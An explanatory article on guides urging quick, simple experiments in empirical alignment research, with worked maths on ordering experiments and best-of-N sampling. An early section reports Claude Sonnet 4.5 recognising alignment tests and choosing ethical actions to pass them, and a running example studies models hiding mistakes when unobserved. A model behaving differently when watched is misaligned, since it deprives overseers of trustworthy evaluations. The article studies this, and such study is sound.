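# Research-process guides that urge quick, simple experiments in empirical alignment work

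## The guides, their authors and the research they address

Empirical alignment research is the branch of AI safety in which researchers experiment on existing AI models to learn how to make AI systems behave as intended. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The methods come from machine learning, the field of building programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.

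An experiment in this field can take a minute (typing a question into a chat window and reading the answer) or several weeks (debugging a new training method and then training a model with it). Both may bear on the same question, and newcomers often don't know which to choose. Since 2017, a few machine-learning researchers and alignment mentors have written guides for them. Most recommend starting with short experiments, simple methods and an early test of whatever part of the plan seems most likely to fail.

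### One project, from day to day

One practical problem in alignment research is finding out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its alignment tests on the model and found a misalignment rate of 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the model had become much better at spotting tests and picked the most ethical action in order to pass. When a team at Anthropic partly suppressed this "evaluation awareness", the rate rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team notes that the intervention could itself have pushed the model towards bad behaviour, but doubts that it did.

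A newcomer who takes on this question starts by writing a scene in which the model is an office assistant with a chance to hide a mistake. She writes two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with a realistic, cluttered inbox. She sends a few dozen messages and reads the answers. If the model writes out its reasoning first (its chain of thought), she also checks that for remarks that the scene seems staged. By the next day she has a short script that sends a few hundred such pairs and has a second model sort the replies into honest and dishonest. This gives her transcripts to read and a percentage for each version, and she uses the gap between the percentages to decide what to try next.

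*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) describes the routine around such experiments. Perez asks the people he supervises to post an update after each full day of work, covering what they did, what they will do next and what is blocking them. They bring plots and a ranked list of next steps to a weekly meeting. Long jobs run overnight so that the results are ready in the morning. Writing the paper takes another two to four weeks or more, partly because it reveals missing experiments. Perez thinks reading other people's papers generally teaches less than running one's own experiments, except at the start of a project or when a closely related paper appears.

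### The tools

The example so far uses only *prompting*, which means writing the text that goes into the model, including the request, the background and any instructions. *Few-shot prompting* adds worked examples of the task to that text. The newcomer might show her sorting model five replies she has labelled by hand before giving it a sixth to sort.

Prompting leaves a model unchanged. *Fine-tuning* trains it further on examples of the wanted behaviour, which alters its weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. The DeepMind team notes that researchers can study evaluation awareness in open models, whose weights anybody can download, by fine-tuning them on documents written for the purpose.

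*Reinforcement learning* also alters the weights, but it doesn't give the model examples to copy. The model produces answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. A related method that takes less compute, best-of-N sampling, draws several answers and keeps the one that scores best, with no training. This project uses reinforcement learning as a tool and also treats it as a possible cause of evaluation awareness. The DeepMind team searched transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's models, for signs of evaluation awareness and found some, though that alone doesn't establish that the training caused it.

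Two more tools work on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on these numbers to detect some property. Given a vector $a$ of activations at one layer, the probe computes $s = w \cdot a + b$, and training sets $w$ and $b$ so that $s$ is positive for prompts that look like tests and negative for the rest. The newcomer could then check whether the activations mark a prompt as a test even when the model's reply gives no hint of it.

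A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from the activations in order to change behaviour. One common recipe averages the activations over two contrasting sets of prompts and takes the difference:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{test}} - \bar{a}_{\text{real}}$$

While the model writes its answer, the researcher replaces $a$ with $a - \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (Nanda, 2025) gives beginners a similar exercise. They have a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then take the difference in mean activations inside GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019. They add this difference to the activations while the model writes, and have another model rate how cheerful the output is. Anthropic's fix for Sonnet 4.5 was cruder. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) explains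 that a single pair of prompts was enough, one saying something like "you're in a test" and the other telling the model it is talking to a real user.

A *baseline* is a simpler or standard method that a researcher runs on the same task for comparison. For example, before a newcomer trusts a probe that detects whether a conversation is a test, she should ask the model directly and count how often it answers correctly. If asking works as well as the probe, she can drop the probe.

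### Guides for machine learning in general

The three oldest guides are not specifically about alignment. *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (Schulman, 2020) addresses "up-and-coming researchers" in machine learning. John Schulman wrote it in December 2017, after two years at OpenAI, for the OpenAI Fellows, a programme for people entering the field, and posted it on his website in January 2020. His examples come from robotics and reinforcement learning, and include a robot that ties knots in rope and a simulated humanoid that learns to run. He refers readers to two older essays on how to do research, by the mathematician Richard Hamming and the physicist Michael Nielsen, and describes his own as covering similar ground for machine learning.

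Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018) has influenced the alignment guides more than any other. Steinhardt treats a project as a series of uncertain steps and considers what order to take them in. The essay, on his Stanford web page, is undated; the year comes from *Research & Careers in Safety*, a course page of the MIT AI Alignment group (MAIA). He draws his cases from machine learning and mathematics and expects the principles to apply to other uncertain projects. He wrote from his own experience of making little progress for over a year, then finishing a project every four months on average after changing his approach. This is one person's account of his own output, and he grants that other changes contributed.

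Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, wrote *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* for engineers who understand how a network layer works but still cannot train a good network. He published it on 25 April 2019, a few weeks after his tweet on common mistakes drew far more attention than he expected. Unlike the other guides, this one warns against haste. Karpathy writes that a "fast and furious" approach "does not work and only leads to suffering". In *Training Deep Learning Models* (2022), one practitioner recalls being almost in tears on reading this after years of telling people the same thing.

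Karpathy's advice conflicts with the other guides less than it seems to. He writes about training networks, where a mistake often produces no error message, only a somewhat worse network. The newcomer with her two inbox scenes is questioning a model that someone else trained, so silent bugs can occur in fewer places, though her sorting script is one of them. Karpathy also recommends starting with something simple and checking each addition before making the next.

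### Guides for alignment researchers

The alignment guides appeared mostly on LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, where much alignment research is first posted. LessWrong's *Research Taste*, a topic page for such advice, lists the dates of the two best-known early guides.

Lawrence Chan, who had earlier done research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, posted *Touch reality as soon as possible* on 3 January 2023. He wrote it in about three hours, after conversations with young people arriving to work on AI safety. Many of them had read a few machine-learning papers and more forum posts, and were trying to build an ambitious project from several recent ideas. At the time, ChatGPT was about a month old and much alignment work was still conceptual. By December 2024, Chan no longer actively recommended the post, because the community had moved far towards experiments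 and many others had published the same advice.

Ethan Perez of Anthropic published his guide on 29 February 2024. He compiled it from tips he had already been giving to collaborators, and part of it sets out the default rules for projects he supervises outside the company, including those in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. His advice concerns "highly experimental" work on language models, such as trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour or checking whether its stated reasoning is its real reasoning. He explicitly leaves out interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In January 2025, John Hughes, a former MATS mentee, and Perez added a practical companion, *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, 2025), with advice on editors and command-line tools and two repositories of shared code.

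Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which tries to explain models' behaviour from their internal workings. His *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), published on 26 April 2025, is the first of four posts. The second covers mindset, the third covers research taste, and the last, *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (Nanda, 2025), appeared on 12 May. Nanda credits Gemini 2.5 Pro as co-author of the first post, having given it his old blog posts and a long voice memo. He wrote for interpretability researchers but hoped the advice would apply to any experimental science with quick feedback. His guide to becoming an interpretability researcher, last updated on 2 September 2025, is for people earlier in their careers. It assumes readers know basic Python and some introductory machine learning and have no mentor, and it invites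 them to apply to his MATS group.

The DeepMind post of December 2025 addresses a more senior audience. Nanda's team wrote it to explain why they had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and to urge other interpretability researchers in companies and universities to make a similar change. Its practical advice follows from the new strategy, and its first example is the Sonnet 4.5 case.

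Chan returned to the subject on 2 April 2026 with *My most common research advice*, a post whose subtitle is the advice itself, "do quick sanity checks". Other recent advice is about working with AI agents, programs that write and run code on their own. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* encourages people on short safety projects to let a model write their code. *You and Your Research Agent*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes what the company's staff learned from running experiments with agents.

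The alignment guides are not independent of one another. Chan refers readers to Steinhardt for the detailed version of his main point. Perez takes from Steinhardt the principle that a researcher should "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate", and says that most of his own tips centre on it. The DeepMind team thanks Steinhardt and Chan among the people who made its points earlier. MATS also connects some of the authors, since Perez and Nanda both mentor there and its participants were among the newcomers Chan had in mind. Agreement among these guides is therefore weaker evidence for their advice than agreement among people who had never read each other.

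### How the guides circulate

On the LessWrong topic page, Perez's guide had 206 points and Chan's had 121. The site's podcast, LessWrong (Curated & Popular), carries a narrated version of Perez's guide. Points measure approval on one forum. Organisations that train newcomers provide better evidence because they pass the guides on to people who then have to do the work.

Posts that link to Perez's guide include a MATS curriculum from October 2024, three calls for applications from LASR Labs (a research training programme) between April 2025 and March 2026, and the May 2026 announcement of Geodesic Research. One of Perez's mentees used GPT-4 to turn the guide into flashcards. At MIT, MAIA ends its alignment course with a week on research practice, and the recommended readings include Schulman, Steinhardt, Nanda's post on writing papers and another piece by Perez. The learning objectives divide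 a project into exploration, hypothesis-testing and distillation, almost the same stages that Nanda uses.

Some of this advice now also goes to AI agents. One reader of Nanda's sequence distilled the first post into standing instructions for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and intends to do the same for an automated safety researcher that their organisation is building. With these longer instructions, the agent completed a fine-tuning experiment that it had failed at with simpler ones. The reader reports doing no systematic test, so it is unclear whether the advice caused the improvement.

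Automated research of this kind is already under way. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its "automated alignment researchers", AI agents set to reduce specific failures such as deception, had found a method that outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. Anthropic was reporting on its own systems, but the result makes a question from a reader's comment on Perez's guide more pressing. The reader asked whether speed is still the skill worth teaching if anybody with an agent can try out an idea within hours, and suspects that the hard part is now keeping a sense of direction and noticing which results matter.

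## Ordering experiments by information gained per hour

Perez's principle of reducing uncertainty as fast as possible comes from Steinhardt, who developed it for projects with several uncertain steps that must all succeed. The newcomer studying evaluation awareness could easily have such a project. Say she wants to know whether an open model lies more often once it stops recognising tests. She needs a script that sorts honest replies from dishonest ones and a steering vector that suppresses the model's recognition of tests. If either is impossible, she can't do the project.

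Most people would write the script first, because they know how. Steinhardt used to work this way, from the easiest part to the hardest. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* he recalls struggling with an algorithm until it had the statistical properties he wanted, then realising that it was too inflexible for realistic use. He had to rethink the whole plan because he couldn't swap in a different hard part, and most of the easy work went to waste.

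Starting with the easy steps is a good warm-up, and Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time*, a retelling of the essay for business readers, adds that it helps prevent procrastination. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a less flattering explanation, that even smart people avoid, often without noticing, whichever part of a project would show them they are doing the wrong thing.

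Steinhardt advises starting with whichever step is "most informative per unit time". This can differ from starting with the hardest step, because a step may seem hard either because it is likely to fail or because it takes a long time. A researcher who has done many long, tricky calculations may find another one hard, yet be confident of finishing it in a few days. She should first do a short task of an unfamiliar kind, which is more likely to hit an unforeseen problem. Steinhardt would usually start with the short task even if the calculation were more likely to fail, because the task takes hours rather than days.

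### Two ways to measure it

Steinhardt gives two measures and applies both to the same pair of steps. Step A takes half an hour and has a 90% chance of success, while step C takes four hours and has a 40% chance. The letters come from Commoncog's version, which also includes a step B between them, discussed below. For the newcomer, A could be the sorting script and C the steering vector.

One measure is the time she can expect to save. Suppose a failure shows only at the end of a step. If she does A first, there is a 10% chance that it fails and spares her the four hours of C, which is worth 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average. If she does C first, there is a 60% chance that it fails and spares her the half hour of A, worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes. So A goes first. The expected totals show the same six-minute gap:

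- A first: 30 + 0.9 × 240 = 246 minutes
- C first: 240 + 0.4 × 30 = 252 minutes

Modest changes would reverse this order. If C took two hours instead of four, or if A had a 95% chance of success, C should go first. Easiest-first is correct if every step has the same chance of success, since the quickest should then go first, but Steinhardt thinks the steps of a project rarely have equal chances.

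The other measure drops the assumption that failure shows only at the end. The newcomer probably won't work on her steering vector for four hours and discover in the last minute that it's hopeless. Steinhardt instead supposes that failure can turn up at any moment, and that the chance of it turning up in the next minute doesn't depend on how long she has already worked. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. If failures arrive at a rate λ per hour, the chance of getting through $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting that equal to the chance of success $p$ and solving gives

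$$\lambda = \frac{\log(1/p)}{T}$$

with the natural logarithm. For A this is log(1/0.9)/0.5, or 0.21 per hour. For C it is log(1/0.4)/4, or 0.23 per hour. Now C goes first. The order flips because a step that is likely to fail will, on this assumption, often fail early, so she seldom pays for all four hours. Her expected time on C drops from 240 minutes to 157, while A barely changes (30 to 28). Doing C first then takes about 168.5 minutes on average, against 170 for A first.

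So the two measures disagree about a pair of steps whose order hardly matters. Steinhardt says both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong in practice. Commoncog suggests estimating how long it would take to *discover* a blocker rather than to finish the step. In programming, discovering one sometimes takes the first hour of reading about the problem and sometimes half a day of prototyping.

Steinhardt has another example where the order does matter. One step takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, and another takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. If failures show only at the end of a step, doing the short step first takes 9.8 hours on average and doing it last takes 13.8. Ranking the steps by failure rate also puts the short one first, at 0.215 per hour compared with 0.009 for the long one.

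He estimates that sorting steps this way makes a researcher two to three times as efficient, though he offers no data for this. In the last example, the researcher becomes 1.4 times as efficient, which would rise to 4.3 times if the short step had only a 10% chance of success. His estimate is plausible for researchers whose plans often contain a nearly hopeless step near the end, but too high for those whose plans mostly work.

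### One rule for any number of steps

Steinhardt considers the failure rate the more practical measure, because he thinks the time-saved calculation becomes intractable with more than two steps. $K$ steps have $K!$ possible orders, or about 3.6 million for ten steps, but a simple sort finds the best order without checking them all. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) credits Mitten (1960), Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969) with proving this independently and in different contexts.

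The proof is short enough to give here. Let step $i$ succeed with probability $p_i$ and fail with probability $q_i = 1 - p_i$, independently of the others. Let $t_i$ be the expected time spent on the step once it begins, allowing for the possibility of stopping early. The expected total time is

$$t_1 + p_1 t_2 + p_1 p_2 t_3 + \dots$$

since a researcher reaches each step only if all the earlier ones succeeded. Now take any two neighbouring steps, $i$ and $j$, and let $P$ be the chance of getting as far as the first of them. Doing $i$ and then $j$ adds $P(t_i + p_i t_j)$ to the total, and doing $j$ and then $i$ adds $P(t_j + p_j t_i)$. The swap doesn't affect anything before the pair. It doesn't affect anything after the pair either, because the researcher goes on only if both succeed, and the chance of that is the same in either order. So $i$ should come first when

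$$t_i + p_i t_j < t_j + p_j t_i$$

which rearranges to $t_i q_j < t_j q_i$, or

$$\frac{q_i}{t_i} > \frac{q_j}{t_j}.$$

Of two adjacent steps, the one with the higher chance of failure per expected hour should come first. If a list isn't sorted by this ratio, some step comes directly before one with a higher ratio, and swapping the two shortens the project's expected length. The expected length is therefore shortest when the steps run from highest ratio to lowest.

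This also explains why Steinhardt's two measures disagreed. Both are the same rule, with different assumptions about when a failure shows. If failure shows only at the end of a step, the expected time is the full length of the step, and the ratio $q/t$ is 0.1/0.5 = 0.20 per hour for A and 0.6/4 = 0.15 per hour for C. If failure can show at any moment, the expected time is $q/\lambda$, so the ratio is exactly λ.

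The proof does need the steps to be independent, and it needs the researcher to be free to do them in any order. Commoncog's version of the example breaks the second condition, because step B there can't start until A is done. Commoncog sets B aside and compares only A with C, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose B takes half an hour and has a 50% chance of success. Then A followed by B has a 55% chance of failing somewhere, and takes 0.95 hours on average even if failures show only at the end. That is 0.58 per hour, far ahead of C on either assumption. A dull, safe step can deserve to go first because it opens the way to a risky one. Since the 1970s, researchers have extended the sort into efficient algorithms for many dependencies of this kind. (The author of the Commoncog post disowned it in October 2023, on the grounds that ideas from investing often don't carry over to careers. The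 arithmetic isn't what he objected to.)

Ordering experiments this way depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Steinhardt admits that he made up the numbers in his examples, and in practice he only sorts steps into rough buckets of likelihood. His time estimates are better, off by about 30% on average, though some are off by much more. He says people can improve at estimating time within a few weeks by breaking work into pieces of 20 minutes to 2 hours and logging how long each one took. A friend of Commoncog's author complained that the probabilities might be made up. The author replied that people make such judgements anyway, so they may as well use a sensible framework.

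I think a better answer is that when two ratios are close, a bad estimate can easily reverse the order, but the wrong order wastes little time (six minutes, for A and C). When the wrong order would waste a lot of time, the ratios are usually far apart. In the example with the 12-hour and 2-hour steps, they differ more than twentyfold, so a researcher would have to misjudge her chances very badly to choose the wrong order.

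### Testing the risky step before doing it

Steinhardt expects a larger gain from running a quick test of whether a step is feasible before trying to finish it. He calls this de-risking, and his basic pattern is "De-risk all components (to the extent feasible), then execute."

His example is a project in which a researcher must assemble a dataset and then train a model on it. Assembling the data is slow, because she has to find disk space, convert the files to a usable format and merge in other sources. Before doing this work, she can download a few thousand examples, read several by hand and compute some summary statistics. If she does this with four datasets and none is suitable, she may conclude that no suitable one exists, without having trained anything.

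The sorting rule shows how much such a test can be worth. Suppose the newcomer spends 20 minutes building a crude steering vector from a single pair of prompts and reading a handful of outputs. Suppose also that this catches half of the cases in which step C would fail, and never rejects a vector that would have worked. The test then has a 30% chance of ending the project in a third of an hour, a ratio of 0.9 per hour. Step A's was 0.2. So she should run the test, then write the script, then do the full work on the vector. Her expected total is

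$$20 + 0.7 \times (30 + 0.9 \times 240) = 192 \text{ minutes}$$

compared with 246 before. A test that sometimes rejected good vectors would be worth less than this.

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez points out that with language models the test can be a single message to a chatbot, typed on a phone. He thinks researchers who choose the quickest test each time can learn ten or more times as much per hour about what will work. This is his impression from experience, not a measurement, but it is possible because sending a message takes so much less time than launching a large training run.

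Steinhardt also recommends measuring a *ceiling*, the best performance a system could reach. If a system has three parts and one is hard to build, the researcher can substitute a version that cheats, for instance by looking up the correct answers. If the system still does badly, there's no point in building the honest version. The newcomer could cheat by labelling thirty replies herself instead of writing the sorting script. She shouldn't cheat on the part she doubts most, only on the others, because that would hide what she needs to find out.

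A slow, brute-force program can serve a similar purpose when the fast version is merely tedious to write, and the researcher can later use it to check the fast version. In theoretical work, Steinhardt looks for counterexamples and runs simulations before trying to prove a result.

### Where "simple first" fits in

Steinhardt argues against starting with the easy steps of a project, while most of the guides tell newcomers to start with simple methods. The two pieces of advice are compatible because they apply to different choices. Every step of a project must succeed, but a researcher needs only one method to work for each step. If a prompt makes the model behave as she wants, she doesn't have to fine-tune it.

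For alternatives, where one success is enough, the best order runs from the lowest ratio of cost to chance of *success* to the highest. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of the mathematics, gives both this rule and the one above. The swapping proof also works here, with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. Simple methods tend to come early in this order because their cost is so low, even when their chances are modest.

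The newcomer can follow both rules by running the quickest test of the riskiest part. She starts with the steering vector because her project is most likely to fail there, and she builds it as simply as she can because that may be enough. Spending an afternoon perfecting the sorting script would be easy, but she wouldn't learn much from it.

How good do a simple method's chances have to be? Suppose it costs $c$ and would suffice with probability $s$, and the alternative is a build that costs $B$ and is sure to work. Going straight to the build costs $B$. Trying the simple method first costs $c + (1-s)B$ on average, which is less whenever

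$$s > \frac{c}{B}.$$

Suppose a researcher can try prompts for two days before committing to a custom training method that would take 60. Trying prompts first saves time on average if they have more than a 2/60, or 3.3%, chance of working. Before anybody has tried them, it's hard to be confident that the chance is lower than that. The threshold is even lower if the custom method might fail too. For example, it falls to 2.3% if that method has a 70% chance of working.

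The case for trying another simple method weakens as similar ones fail. If careful prompting has failed, a slightly different prompt is less likely to work than the first one was. Five two-day attempts take up to ten days in total, so to be worth trying they need roughly a 17% chance between them that one will suffice. Before each attempt, the researcher should use updated odds to reconsider whether it is worthwhile. She also needs to decide beforehand what result would be good enough, so that she can tell whether a method suffices.

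### When one failure settles little

A reader's comment under Perez's guide challenges the whole approach. The reader argues that abstract ideas in deep learning are hard, perhaps impossible, to refute, and that one failed attempt teaches little that carries over to other problems. The reader therefore thinks researchers should try many distinct approaches to find one deep insight that does generalise. The comment also recommends the slides of Michael Bernstein, who taught Stanford's introductory course on computer science research, as easier to apply to alignment work than Steinhardt's essay.

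In *Velocity in Research*, Bernstein says that nearly every project has a "swamp", a long stretch where it gets stuck because the model performs badly or the engineering keeps breaking. Progress is a poor measure of a researcher in a swamp, since she may have none to show for weeks. Bernstein prefers to measure velocity, which is how much ground she covers in that time, whether or not it leads anywhere. He counts a week in which a student tries many creative ideas as a good one, even if they all fail.

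To raise velocity, he tells students to choose one question for the week, then separate the *core*, which they need to answer it, from the *periphery*, which they can fake, simplify or assume. One of his projects used an algorithm that learned by trial and error how a team should organise itself. Nobody knew whether it would learn fast enough to be useful, so before connecting it to real teams, his group ran a simulation using invented but roughly plausible numbers for how much each team would benefit from each arrangement. The algorithm settled quickly enough to justify continuing the project.

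*Velocity in Research*, Miranda's later version of the lecture, applies this to language models. It discusses the belief that models gain some abilities in sudden jumps as they grow, and the suspicion that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. To test this quickly, Miranda's group changed only the scoring rule. They used modular arithmetic because they could generate as many questions as they liked, and they used GPT-3.5 through its online interface to avoid the trouble of running open models on their own machines. When they wondered whether small test sets were also to blame, they could generate more arithmetic questions, whereas a test in Persian would have required hiring Persian speakers.

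Steinhardt would accept much of the reader's objection. He writes that a failed experiment gives little information on its own, since the researcher may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to implement the idea. An approach with three steps and ten ways to do each has 1,000 combinations, and he finds that the steps usually interact too much to test separately. So he tries to rule out whole approaches by asking *why* an attempt failed. He once spent months on different methods before he saw that they were all failing for the same reason, though he'd had the data to see it within a couple of weeks. He also sets a high bar for ruling out an approach. Feeling discouraged after a few attempts isn't enough, but he considers it a good reason to look for a proper argument.

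The main disagreement is over whether such arguments are available. A counterexample can rule out a technique in mathematics, but a deep learning method may fail because the idea is wrong or because somebody chose a bad learning rate, and the results can look the same. Suppose a researcher gives an idea a 40% chance of being right, and a right idea would work in any one quick implementation only 20% of the time. She should still give it 35% after one failure and 18% after five independent failures, so the failures are evidence against the idea but far from a refutation.

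This limits where the sorting rule applies. The rule assumes that a failure ends the project, or at least the plan, and so saves the time the later steps would have taken. Some questions can be settled that clearly. The newcomer can find out in an afternoon whether her dataset contains any examples of deception, or whether her sorting model agrees with her own labels. But when she asks whether a steering vector can suppress test recognition, she learns little from one failed attempt. She can try alternatives, any one of which would do, so she needs to get through them quickly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, she'll need 20 on average, which takes 20 days at one a day and 5 days at four a day. Perez similarly says elsewhere in his guide that the first thing to work may be the 5th or the 20th on the list.

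Bernstein also has an ordering rule. He pairs velocity with a skill he calls *vectoring*, and Stanford's *CS 197 · Fall 2026* (2026) still schedules a lecture on each. In *Vectoring in Research*, he has students list their untested hunches and risky decisions, rank them by importance and uncertainty, and test only the top one, in about a week. When every test takes the same time, sorting by chance of failure per hour gives the same order as sorting by chance of failure, so in that case his procedure comes close to Steinhardt's. The contrast between the two is sharper in the reader than in their own writing.

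Perez replied to the comment and agreed that velocity helps, but added that researchers working on language models should rarely be in a swamp. Because the field moves so fast, he argued, it has far more easy discoveries left than almost any other, and someone who is stuck has probably used up the ones nearby and should look elsewhere. Bernstein gives nearly the opposite advice. He warns that students typically abandon a project after a week in the swamp, when they should be trying things faster, and that their next project will have a swamp too.

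Neither cites evidence beyond his own experience, and each may be right about the people he has in mind. Perez's advice suits a researcher who would be happy with any of several good results. It suits the newcomer less well if she chose evaluation awareness because safety tests depend on solving it, since an easier discovery in another area wouldn't solve that problem. Perez allows for this case, saying that high velocity is also the way through a swamp when someone really needs to solve a particular problem.

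## From a chat prompt to reinforcement learning: the order for changing model behaviour

Perez turns the rule of trying cheap alternatives first into a fixed list. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* gives six ways of "getting models to do something", in the order to try them:

1. Ask for the behaviour in a chat window, sending 10 to 100 messages.
2. Add 1 to 10 hand-written examples to the prompt.
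3. Fill the prompt with labelled examples from a dataset.
4. Draw several answers and keep the best one (best-of-N sampling).
5. Fine-tune a model on good examples.
6. Train it with reinforcement learning.

Perez tells readers to skip a step only if they have "a very strong reason". He doesn't list any, but two seem clear. A researcher who wants to know whether reinforcement learning causes evaluation awareness can't replace the training with a prompt, because the training is what she is studying. And if her task has no labelled data, she can't do the third step. Expecting prompts to fail is a weaker reason, because even a small chance of replacing a week of fine-tuning is worth an hour of chatting.

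Perez used this order in several projects, including one in which language models wrote evaluation questions. Suppose the newcomer wants 500 questions that test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. At ten minutes each, writing them by hand would take her about two weeks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety tests go wrong, recommends questions with a verifiable answer, several versions in which the user takes different positions, and controls for the order of the options. It also recommends measuring agreement and correctness separately, since a model can be polite to a user without accepting a false claim. She turns these recommendations into a checklist and decides in advance to stop once nine in ten questions pass it.

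### Prompting in three steps

She begins by describing to several chat models the kind of question she wants and reading what they write. Perez advises being very explicit, giving the model all the background, and adding an instruction against each common mistake. After fifty messages she has a much better prompt and a list of remaining problems. In some questions the user's claim is true, and others ask about politics, where there is no right answer for a model to abandon. This takes an afternoon at most, and she should move on when the same mistakes keep appearing even though the prompt forbids them.

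Next she writes up to ten questions herself and adds them to the prompt. She can borrow the format from SycophancyEval, a test whose templates appear in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). In one template the user asks a factual question, suggests a wrong answer and admits to being unsure. In another the user replies "Are you sure?" to whatever the model answered. Good examples take an hour or two to write, and they convey the format better than a description does. The main danger is that the model copies them too closely. If all ten examples are about capital cities, most of the new questions will be too. She should vary the examples, and move on only if the quality is still uneven.

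In the third step, she replaces her ten examples with as much labelled data as the prompt can hold. SycophancyEval uses 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 817 from TruthfulQA, two collections of factual questions. Its multiple-choice items include a neutral wording, a wording with the user's mistaken belief, and the correct answer. Her work at this step is finding such data and converting it to her format. She should keep some of it out of the prompt so she can compare it with the model's questions later.

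She should also ask whether she still needs a model to write questions. If trivia is good enough, she can use the dataset and the project is finished. She may instead want questions about medicine and law, where a sycophantic answer could do real harm, and so carry on. If 500 examples in the prompt give no better questions than 50, more are unlikely to help, and it's time for the next step.

### Best-of-N sampling

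Now the model writes N versions of each question, a scorer rates them, and she keeps the highest-rated one. The scorer can be another language model with her checklist in its prompt, or a reward model, which is a network trained on human judgements to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Perez considers an N of 8 "alright" and 100 "great". The method needs little tuning. Temperature controls how random the output is, and he suggests sampling at 1 and lowering it to about 0.8 if the samples are poor.

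He warns that a reward model's score means nothing on its own. It can only be compared with scores for other answers to the same prompt, which is the only comparison best-of-N makes. If the newcomer wants a single pass mark for all 500 questions, she has to put the scores on a common scale. Perez does this by also scoring a fixed reference reply, such as a refusal, in each context. If the answer scores $s$ and the reference scores $s_0$, the probability that the answer is the better of the two is

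$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - s_0)}}.$$

If best-of-N fails and the winners look no better to her than the losers, the scorer is at fault. If the scorer picks well but all the candidates are bad, the problem is the model that writes them. When one candidate in 20 passes her checklist, a batch of 8 has a 34% chance of containing a good one, and a batch of 100 has a 99% chance. When only one in 1,000 passes, a batch of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none, and she has a reason to start training.

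### Why it can stand in for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also makes high-scoring answers more common. Developers usually limit how far it can change the model, by subtracting a penalty from the reward $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the trained model and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the outputs have moved. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to give an answer than the original model, averaged over the trained model's answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

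We can do the same calculation for best-of-N, treating the selection as if it were a new model. Rank every answer the model might give from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that a random answer is equally likely to have any rank $u$. The best of N answers ranks below $u$ only if all N do, which has probability $u^N$. So best-of-N makes an answer of rank $u$ more likely by a factor of $N u^{N-1}$. The average of $\log u$ over the selected answers is $-1/N$, which gives

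$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

That is about 1.2 nats for N = 8, so a selected answer is typically about 3 times as likely as before. For N = 100, it is about 3.6 nats, and a selected answer is typically about 37 times as likely.

Many papers had used this formula as the exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. The calculation above assumes that the model never gives the same answer twice. If the model instead answers only yes or no, each half the time, and the scorer prefers yes, best-of-N can at most make it always answer yes. That is a shift of log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is, while the formula gives 3.6 for N = 100. The formula is accurate when every possible answer has a probability far below $1/N^2$. Paragraph-length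 answers to evaluation questions usually meet this condition.

They also prove that a best-of-N answer beats an ordinary one at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, which is 89% for N = 8 and 99% for N = 100. The limit holds because each of N + 1 random answers is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-N selects from only N of them.

In several earlier experiments that Beirami and colleagues cite, best-of-N gained at least as much reward as reinforcement learning for the same shift in outputs. Perez makes a similar point about WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser. So if best-of-N with a decent scorer doesn't give the newcomer better questions, she has little reason to expect that reinforcement learning with the same scorer will.

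Perez recommends running best-of-N before any reinforcement learning experiment because it also tests the reward quickly, showing what high-reward answers look like without any training. Suppose the newcomer reads the top-rated questions from batches of 100 and finds that the user's mistakes are all absurd, such as insisting that Paris is in Spain. Her checklist asked for a clear error, so the scorer rated the most obvious errors highest. She can fix the scorer's instructions and rescore the questions she already has. If she had found the fault after a training run, she would have had to train again.

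But a clean result doesn't prove that the reward is sound. Best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely. If one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the scorer, the trick will turn up in about 1% of batches of 100, or about five of her 500. She could easily miss those, while a long reinforcement learning run could make the trick appear in almost every answer.

### Supervised fine-tuning and the loss check

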